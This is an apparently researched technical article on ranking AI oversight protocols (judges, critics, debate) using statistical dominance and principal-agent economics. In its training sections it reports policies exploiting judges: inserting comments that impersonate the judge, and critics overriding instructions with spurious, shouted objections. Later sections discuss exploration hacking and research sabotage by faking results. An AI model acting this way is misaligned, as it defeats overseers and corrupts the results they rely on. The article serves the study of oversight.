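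A ranking survives training if it holds for every kind of output separately. Suppose randomly flipping a quarter of A's verdicts would give B's acceptance rates for right answers, plain errors and persuasive errors. A then dominates B whatever mix of outputs the model produces. Both protocols also reward the three kinds of answer in the same order, with gaps half as large under B, so they train the model toward the same behavior at different speeds. Like A, B would accept persuasive errors more often than right answers (75% versus 70%). To check for this dominance, a developer would need to know which kinds of output training will produce.

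False acceptances don't always rise with training. When Zhang trained three families of small models with leaky test suites, the share of false passes stayed flat in two families and drifted down in the third. Under the simple model, this may be because a wrong program that gets through the tests passes every time, as a right one does if the tests are sound, so both earn the same reward.

### Training with a judge, a critic or an answer checker

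Kenton and colleagues measured these changes while training a language model, the policy, on competition mathematics. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. The judge solved 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

They compared three kinds of reward:

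- **Judge alone.** The solver's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that favour its solution.
- **Judge with critic.** The policy also plays a critic, who argues against the solution before the judge votes. If the solver earns r, the critic earns 1 − r, and the same model learns both roles.
- **Answer checker.** A program compares the final answer with a reference answer. This gives a rough upper limit, because a developer who had reference answers for every task wouldn't need a judge.

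| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Judge's correlation with the truth during training | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily | Declined |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stable for much longer | Held up |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | No judge | Levelled off |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker.

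With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. If the judge's two acceptance rates had stayed fixed, fewer right answers would have meant fewer acceptances, so at least one rate must have risen. The judge's correlation with the truth also fell, so the increase was probably in false acceptances. The solutions support this, because the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

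The difference in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic gave the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also includes only three runs with the judge alone, four with the critic and one with the checker. Lasting accuracy matters more in practice, since a developer without reference answers couldn't tell when to stop training. But the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in the judge's decline.

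Two other changes that were meant to make judging easier made training worse. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it read one at a time. This fits the earlier evidence that comparisons are sensitive to irrelevant differences. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline.

A model can also learn to exploit a weak spot on some problems and then exploit it on many others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on many questions, while each question needs its own mathematics.

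### When the critic exploits the judge

Training changes the critic as well as the solver. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward had overridden that instruction. A table measured with the untrained critic would describe evidence the judge no longer receives.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a separate summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. A possible reason is that when the judge rejects nearly everything, its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers both approach zero, so the solver earns almost the same reward for either.

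Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, prevented this. The critic still used bold type and capital letters to demand a rejection. The limits may also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake properly. With a fixed critic, a long critique that contains a shorter one can't be less informative. A critic in training may use the extra words to persuade rather than inform, so we can no longer tell from the design alone whether the longer or shorter critique is better.

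Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that work, the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so we can't tell from them why the critic's behaviour was a bigger problem in one than in the other.

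The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge's falls, because spurious objections can get right answers rejected without removing the solver's incentive to solve the problem. Suppose such objections cut C's acceptance rate for right answers from 60% to 30% and leave its rate for wrong ones at 5%. At an even prior, the judge's accuracy drops from 77.5% to 62.5%, but the solver is still six times as likely to win with a right answer as with a wrong one. A persuasive solver does more damage because it directly raises the reward for wrong answers.

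Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic for a similar reason. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. A developer who wants to keep using the critiques after training to decide which answers to release can't tolerate as much dishonesty.

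Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its correlation with the truth held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well with the critique alone, and worst with no critic. Accuracy followed the same order. When the solver could reply, accuracy with the weakened judge was almost the same as with the standard judge and a critic. The weakened judge's correlation started lower but declined at a similar rate, so they suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, which is the only one of the two that a comparison made before training measures.

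### Informing a judge and rewarding honesty

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using reference answers to reward it. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A model can therefore have the information an overseer needs but little practical incentive under the protocol to share it.

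The agent score difference of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, log p₁ − log p₀, measures the incentive directly. Here p₁ is the probability that the judge believes a truthful agent, and p₀ is the probability that the judge believes a lying one. In the earlier example these were 0.8 and 0.6, which gives a score of 0.29. They needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

The score agrees with judge accuracy in one important case, a debate between two identical debaters who speak at the same time. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater we call the agent, so p₀ = 1 − p₁. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 gives the false one 0.2, for a score of 1.39. Any increase in p₁ raises both accuracy and the score.

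Consultancy has no such link. The judge in that example believes truthful consultants with probability 0.8 and lying ones with probability 0.6. A more sceptical judge, who believes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.15, has a higher score, 0.69 against 0.29. But if consultants argue for the true answer half the time, the sceptical judge gives that answer a lower average probability, 0.575 against 0.60.

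The scale of the reward matters too. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₀). If we treat acceptance rates as the judge's probabilities, C gives the stronger incentive for honesty under the logarithmic score (2.48, against 1.10 for A), but A gives the stronger incentive under the squared-error score (1.20, against 1.10 for C).

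In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, debate had the highest average score of the protocols tested. Consultancy scored lower than a protocol in which the judge answers without help and the AI is rewarded for agreeing. The researchers told the AI models which answer to defend, so the test measures the reward for honest and dishonest arguments that current models can write on request. Training might produce more effective dishonest arguments.

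A developer can choose a reward for each possible signal instead of using the verdict itself as the reward. For example, if a judge believed false answers more often than true ones, the developer could reward the AI for being disbelieved. Economists have studied how to choose such rewards since the 1970s.

### What economists know about monitoring

In a moral hazard problem, an employer can't observe how a worker behaves but sees a signal that depends on it. The employer decides in advance what to pay for each signal. Better monitoring makes good conduct cheaper to reward because pay depends less on luck.

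Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an extra signal y is worth using if the employer already sees an outcome x. Let f(x, y; a) be their joint probability when the worker takes action a. The extra signal is worthless if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) h(x, a)

for some functions g and h, because x then contains everything the pair reveals about the action. In every other case, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, however noisy y is. Economists call this the informativeness principle. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman is paid according to how long a machine runs. Learning whether it broke down because of a part outside the repairman's control allows a better contract. The proof assumes that the worker dislikes risk and has a single best response to the original contract.

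The principle compares a signal with a larger one that includes it. Holmstrom believed that Blackwell's order was the only general way to compare signals when neither includes the other. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed how to find the cheapest payments that induce a given action when the worker's utility is separable, meaning that it equals the value of the pay minus the disutility of the action. In such problems, a signal that dominates another in Blackwell's order never makes the action more expensive to induce.

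The employer doesn't need dominance to rank two systems. *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model* (Kim, 1995) shows that one system is better if its likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each signal points towards one action over another, are a mean-preserving spread of the other's. This condition ranks more pairs than Blackwell's theorem does, but *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* finds that the condition can seldom rank two policies for deciding when to audit.

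*Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid* (Chen 2025) gives an exact condition for ranking protocols when payments have an upper and a lower limit. Suppose the employer can pay anything from 0 to 1 after each signal. Each payment scheme then gives a list of expected payments, one for each state, and P ranks above Q if P can produce every list that Q can. This only requires P to match averages, whereas a garbling has to reproduce the whole distribution of Q's signals. Chen proves that the condition holds exactly when P can induce every action that Q can, and exactly when P never costs more than Q, whatever the two sides' attitudes to risk.

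The weaker order doesn't help with A and C, because it is the same as Blackwell's when there are two states. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) shows that the two orders also agree when there are more states, if no column of either table is a weighted sum of the others. Any accept-or-reject verdict that carries information meets this condition. The weaker order can therefore rank pairs that Blackwell's can't only when the signals are richer than accept or reject, as transcripts are.

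An example shows why A and C remain unranked. Suppose careful work makes an answer right 90% of the time, a shortcut makes it right 40% of the time, and careful work costs the worker 0.1 more than the shortcut. Paying w for each accepted answer makes careful work worthwhile if w × J × 0.5 is at least 0.1. With A, w must be at least 0.33, and the employer pays 0.28 on average because A's judge accepts 84% of careful answers. With C, w must be at least 0.36, but C's judge accepts 54.5% of careful answers, so the employer pays 0.20 on average and C is cheaper. But if careful work costs 0.29 more than the shortcut and payments can't exceed 1, the strongest possible incentive is 0.30 with A and 0.275 with C, so only A can induce careful work.

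### Which of these assumptions fit a trained model?

Several assumptions about employers and workers fit AI training well. A developer fixes the reward rule in advance, usually keeps rewards within set limits, and often can't tell how the model reached its answer. Standard reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, so the model resembles a worker who is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom excluded such workers because an employer who can pay and fine them without limit has no moral hazard problem. Xia's results cover such workers, including when payments are limited.

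An employer loses money when pay goes up, but a reward is only a number in the training program, so C's lower average payment in the last example would save a developer nothing. The developer cares whether any reward rule can make right answers the most rewarding, and how quickly the model learns from that rule.

Economists also usually assume that the worker knows the payment rule and picks the best available action. A model instead finds rewarding outputs by trial and error, and Rad and colleagues point out that such training can't reinforce a type of answer the model never produces. A weakness in the judge may therefore stay harmless until a more capable model or a longer training run produces an answer that exploits it.

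Separability is harder to assess. Chen's and Xia's results both require the worker's attitude to payments to be independent of the action, and without this even Blackwell's order can give the wrong ranking. A penalty for straying from the original model meets this condition if the developer subtracts it from the reward. Methods such as GRPO meet it less well because they rescale each reward by the spread of rewards within its group, so the effect of one acceptance depends on the other attempts in the group.

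The largest mismatch concerns the list of possible actions. In Chen's model each action is a state with its own row in the table, so training can change how often the model takes an action without changing the row. This removes the problem with averages that made A's table misleading, but shows how serious A's weakness is. A's judge accepts 20% of plain errors, 90% of right answers and 100% of persuasive errors. A reward based only on these verdicts must increase with the acceptance rate, decrease with it or stay constant. Right answers have the middle rate, so no such reward can make them the best choice.

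Even a noisy second signal can fix this, as the informativeness principle suggests. Suppose a detector flags 60% of persuasive errors and 5% of all other answers. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for an acceptance and subtracts 0.5 for a flag, the expected reward is 0.875 for a right answer, 0.70 for a persuasive error and 0.175 for a plain error.

The repair works for the three kinds of answer on the list. Training may then produce a fourth kind that neither the judge nor the detector catches, and the developer's table has no row for it. When a critic learns alongside the solver, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues, the existing rows also change, because the judge reads a different critique of the same answer.

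## What would a measured ranking justify?

A developer could rank two protocols by experiment as follows. As before, the calculations are new unless a source is named.

1. Declare the states. "Right" and "wrong" are the minimum. Errors that do different amounts of harm, or that a model in training might exploit, need states of their own.
2. Fix the tasks, the AI models and their instructions, the judge, and the form in which the judge reports a verdict.
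3. Collect answers whose state is known, and run both protocols on the same answers.
4. For each state, calculate how often each signal occurs.
5. Test whether either table is a garbling of the other.
6. Calculate the deficiency in both directions, with a confidence interval for each.

### Labels and records

The labels in the third step can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the 1,140 Python programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and flagged quality problems in 646 of them. One task was to generate a series of dates with both endpoints included, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but code had to return nine to pass the test. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, and the judge accepted it, but it failed the test. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, judges had accepted 90% of supposedly wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they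 saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to faulty tasks.

Mislabelled answers cause the largest underestimate for the protocol that gives the strongest evidence. Suppose 5% of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and 5% of those labelled wrong are really right. An acceptance from protocol C would then seem to multiply the odds that an answer is right by 7.4 instead of 12. For protocol A, the measured factor would fall only from 3 to 2.6.

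The judge's task also has to match the declared states. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges could spot answers that repeated a false claim. Human reviewers looked at 25 answers that the judge had flagged even though they avoided the claim. Of these, 22 contained some other error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear, so none was a clear false alarm.

The verdicts must come from actual runs, with records of what went wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) corrects an earlier version, which reported that judges with access to a reference text had a false-acceptance rate of zero. That figure came from a simulation that used the correct labels in place of the judges' verdicts. When the judges were actually run, they accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims and all 300 clean ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated each other,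 and final accuracy was up to 32 points higher than after the first round. But the program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for the first answer and didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from debating.

### How many cases are enough?

If a judge accepts 90% of 500 right answers, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 87% to 93%. The other row of the table, the judge's error rate on wrong answers, has to be estimated from wrong answers alone. If only 50 of the available answers are wrong, the standard error for a false-acceptance rate of 30% is 6.5 points.

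Measuring how often a judge accepts rare, severe errors takes far more data. When a judge accepts none of n cases, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three). For example, finding no false alarms among 25 flagged answers still allows a false alarm rate of 12%. To show that a judge accepts fewer than one severe error in a thousand, a developer must test it on about 3,000 severe errors and find that it accepts none. If one answer in a thousand contains such an error, collecting that many means checking about three million answers.

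Planting errors is much cheaper, but the result depends on how the developer plants them. In *JuryProbe*, access to a reference gave the best results when the planted errors were changed numbers or names. The 42 accepted claims came from a different test, which used added contradictions that the reference didn't mention. The judges checked for consistency with the reference and often accepted these contradictions.

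### Running the test on published results

In the point estimates calculated earlier from the counts of Elasky and colleagues, debate's verdict dominated consultancy's for three judges. Sampling error could account for some of those results. When Qwen3.5-35B judges programming problems, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 2.9 after debate and by 1.6 after consultancy, a difference far larger than the sampling error. A rejection divides the odds by 14.6 after debate and by 8.2 after consultancy, so it is 1.8 times as strong after debate (95% interval 1.1 to 2.9). Dominance requires debate to be ahead on both measures, and here both leads are significant at the usual level.

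The estimated deficiency of consultancy relative to debate is 0.17, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.22, and the estimated deficiency of debate relative to consultancy is zero. These intervals treat the two protocols' errors as independent, although both protocols were tested on mostly the same problems. Resampling whole problems and recalculating everything each time, as the researchers did for their F1 scores, would be better.

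The result for the logic puzzles is less secure. After debate, Gemini 3 Flash rejected none of 75 right solutions, so its true false-rejection rate could be as high as 4%. At that rate, a rejection after debate would divide the odds that a solution is right by 19, compared with an estimated 38 after consultancy. The data are therefore consistent with debate dominating consultancy, but don't establish it.

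With three or more states, one accept-or-reject table dominates another only if the two satisfy an exact relationship, which sampling error would obscure. The developer should instead ask how large the deficiency could plausibly be.

Comparing detection rates one error type at a time can't establish a Blackwell ranking. Liu gives an example with two monitors that report "no error", "type 1" or "type 2". The first recognises 40% of type 1 errors and 80% of type 2 errors, while the second recognises 39% and 10%. When there is no error, or they fail to recognise one, both choose a report at random, with a 10% chance of "no error" and a 45% chance of each type. The second monitor is worse at recognising both types, yet it isn't a garbling of the first. Reproducing its reports from the first monitor's would require relabelling many "type 2" reports, which would make the "type 1" reports too weak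 as evidence of type 1 errors.

### What studies would need to report

Protocols A and C show that accuracy can't establish dominance. A single error rate isn't enough either. Another method in *JuryProbe* accepted only 1.3% of the corrupted claims, but the judges with a reference would still dominate it if it accepted fewer than about 9% of clean claims. A study should therefore report how many answers were right and how many were wrong, with the count of each verdict for each group.

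If judges state probabilities, the study should publish them with the outcomes. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains how to use a Murphy diagram to compare them. For each threshold θ between 0 and 1, suppose a user releases an answer if the judge's probability that it is right exceeds θ. The loss is θ for releasing a wrong answer and 1 − θ for holding back a right one. The diagram plots the average loss against θ. A protocol with the lower curve at every θ is better under every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule that rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe.

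Murphy diagrams suit a developer who acts directly on the stated probabilities, while the garbling test suits one who recalibrates them first. In both cases, a clear ranking may be hard to find. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) used Murphy diagrams to compare people forecasting world events and found no ranking between most pairs. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) reports that the curves used to compare calibrated predictors nearly always cross in practice, and proposes weaker comparisons for curves that cross once.

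### Replacing one protocol with another

Dominance is enough to justify replacing a protocol if the tasks, models and judge are the same as in the test. The developer also needs to know the new protocol's table, because an acceptance may not mean the same thing as it did under the old protocol.

A developer can accept a small deficiency if some extra loss is tolerable and no single error would be catastrophic. Suppose a developer wants to drop the rebuttals from the programming debates and keep only the critic's opening message. The estimates slightly favour the shorter version. Allowing for sampling error, its deficiency relative to full debate is at most about 0.03, so the change would raise the expected loss by at most about 3% of the worst possible loss. It would cut the cost per problem from 5.9 cents to 2.1 cents. These results apply to judging answers from a fixed model, and rebuttals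 may be worth more when the verdicts are used to train a model.

The ranking needs to be tested again even if only the judge's prompt changes. A simpler prompt had helped Qwen3.5-35B when it judged without a critic, but Elasky and colleagues found that the same prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were unreadable.

### Choosing when the costs are known

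A developer who knows the losses and the share of right answers only has to compare expected losses, which is easier than establishing dominance. Suppose a developer tests protocols A and C on 500 right and 500 wrong answers each, and half of the answers in actual use are right. If a false acceptance is twice as bad as a false rejection, C's expected loss is lower than A's by 0.10, give or take 0.05, so the test is enough to choose C. If a false acceptance is only 1.5 times as bad, the difference is 0.04, give or take 0.04, and the developer would need more cases to be sure, though choosing the wrong protocol would add little to the expected loss.

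A developer who knows only a plausible range for the costs and the mix of answers should check that the same protocol ranks first across that whole range.

### Spending a fixed budget of human time

If one protocol dominates another, then any number of its independent verdicts dominates the same number from the other, as *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* notes. But a person may reach more verdicts per hour with one protocol than with the other. With an even mix of answers and equal losses, A's verdict cuts the expected loss per answer from 0.50 to 0.20, and B's cuts it to 0.35. If a person can judge more than twice as many answers per hour with B, and there are always more answers waiting, B reduces expected loss more per hour even though A dominates it. The developer should therefore compare protocols by how much they reduce expected loss per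 hour.

Taking repeated verdicts from one AI judge may not help. Yang, Hou and Yang tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B using a single verdict, the majority of three and the majority of five, and accuracy was 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. The errors of Qwen3 judges on this dataset had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

Scarce human time may be better used to correct a cheap judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* fits the relationship between a cheap judge's scores and a small set of expensive labels, then uses it to correct the remaining scores. On 4,961 prompts answered by five AI systems, expensive labels for 5% of the data were enough to order 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost. In 50 trials, confidence intervals based on the uncorrected scores never contained the true value. The expensive labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a stronger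 model's labels, which may themselves be wrong.

Human reviewers often see an unrepresentative sample. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a protocol in which a cheap auditor screens every answer, and a more expensive judge reviews everything it flags plus a random share of the rest. Suppose A accepts 900 of 1,000 right answers and 300 of 1,000 wrong ones, and people review everything it rejects and 10% of what it accepts. They review 190 right answers, including 90 that A accepted, and 730 wrong ones, including 30 that A accepted. Calculated from the reviewed answers alone, A's acceptance rate is 47% for right answers and 4% for wrong ones. Counting each reviewed acceptance ten times gives the correct rates of 90% and 30%, but the estimate for wrong answers then depends on just 30 accepted cases.

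### Supporting a premise in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out a paper. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

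Their argument has four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The judge's information matters mainly to the second claim. The judge in this sketch is an AI that simulates human judgement, so the claim needs limits on both how far people depart from the truth and how far the simulation departs from people. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing how far people depart from the truth with trial debates on questions that have known answers. A verdict experiment provides the kind of evidence they ask for, but with three complications.

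First, a ranking puts no upper limit on the judge's error rate, so the safety case needs the table itself. For Qwen3.5-35B, the verdict after debate dominates the verdict after consultancy, but the judge still accepts a third of wrong solutions after debate.

Second, in the sketch, random errors are harmless because they should average out over training, and only systematic errors are a concern. A false-acceptance rate doesn't separate the two, so the developer would also need repeated verdicts on the same answers. The difference also matters at the end of the process, when a paper is released only if it passes several debates, because an error that the judge always accepts would pass them all.

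Third, each debate in the sketch narrows to one small sub-question, and the judge rules only on that. Acceptance rates for whole answers, such as those for the programming problems, don't measure how well the judge handles these sub-questions.

No table of verdicts can support the first claim, which requires that good players exist within realistic limits on computing and that training has converged on nearly the best play. The biggest worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule this out. The second claim also depends on premises unrelated to the judge's accuracy, such as the premise that small errors in the parts of an argument don't change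 its conclusion.

The last two claims are about how the company uses the agent. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions and sabotage needs at least 30 bad ones. If 1% of actions are bad and errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. At 3%, it is about one half. So the case can fail because of a difference in error rates that a test on a few hundred answers would barely detect. An agent that coordinated its errors would also break the assumption of independence.

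Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in those industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, a developer should measure the judge's table before training, when the protocol is still easy to change, and again whenever the model or its tasks change.

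### Tasks without labels

The procedure needs answers whose state is known, but overseers most need help with tasks where nobody can check the answer. A developer might test protocols on code and then use the winner to judge research plans.

There is a reasonable case for applying a ranking measured on one set of tasks to another. If one protocol's transcript contains another's, the ranking of the transcripts holds on every task. A measured ranking can also hold approximately when the tasks change moderately. Suppose debate dominates consultancy on code, and moving to research plans changes each protocol's acceptance rate by at most 5 points in every state. Debate's deficiency relative to consultancy, which is the worst-case error in imitating consultancy's verdicts using debate's, is then at most 0.10 on research plans, because the errors from the two changes add up.

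The mechanism might also carry over to research plans. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was the better classifier, and a research plan may contain a hidden assumption that a good critic would point out. They present this extension to research plans as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

Nobody can confirm the 5-point limit without labels from the new tasks. *Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) uses deficiency to limit the extra loss when a model moves between settings. Its method learns to imitate one setting from another without labels by matching their overall data, but Akdemir acknowledges that it measures only a proxy for deficiency. For a judge, matching overall data can miss whether the judge distinguishes good work from bad. If half of a set of research plans are good and a judge accepts 60% of the set, it could be accepting 90% of the good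 plans and 30% of the bad ones. It could also be accepting 60% of both, in which case its verdict is no help in telling them apart.

A guarantee calibrated on one mix of inputs can fail on another, even if each input is related to the outcome exactly as before. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) shows this for conformal prediction, a popular method for putting reliable error ranges around predictions. Two-state tables have the same weakness, since each row averages over many kinds of answer.

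Rankings change even between tasks that have labels. Yang, Hou and Yang found a different best judge on each of three sets of pairwise comparisons. On one set, the smallest Qwen3 judge was 46% accurate and the largest was 68% accurate. On another, their accuracies were 78% and 77%. These results rank judges rather than protocols, but the judge is part of every verdict experiment.

Some tasks may not have well-defined states. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a later AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, but current protocols assume that one person can judge each part of a problem clearly and correctly. Splitting a problem up still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

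The arguments against extending a ranking to a new domain seem stronger when the evidence comes from only one or two kinds of task. A developer could improve the evidence by treating a labelled domain as if it had no labels. It would rank the protocols on code, logic and law, predict the ranking for medicine, and then check the prediction against the medical labels. If such predictions usually succeeded across very different domains, extending the ranking to research plans would be more reasonable. If they failed, the developer would know not to rely on the ranking there.

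The developer could do better still by labeling a small sample of the new tasks, either by having experts spend days on it or by waiting to see which plans worked. *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses such a sample to check whether a correction to a cheap judge's scores still holds in each new setting. In its experiments, the correction worked for three new systems but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, and the check detected the error. The paper also distinguishes ranking the systems, which requires only that errors in the correction don't change their order, from estimating how good each one is, which requires those errors to average zero.

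Without labels, a protocol can sometimes limit errors by design. For example, each check in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. That limit must hold however the conversation has gone so far, because the model's answers can influence which questions the person asks next. The protocol then relies on checks whose error rates someone can prove or test separately, instead of on labelled answers, but nobody yet knows how to devise such checks for most research plans.
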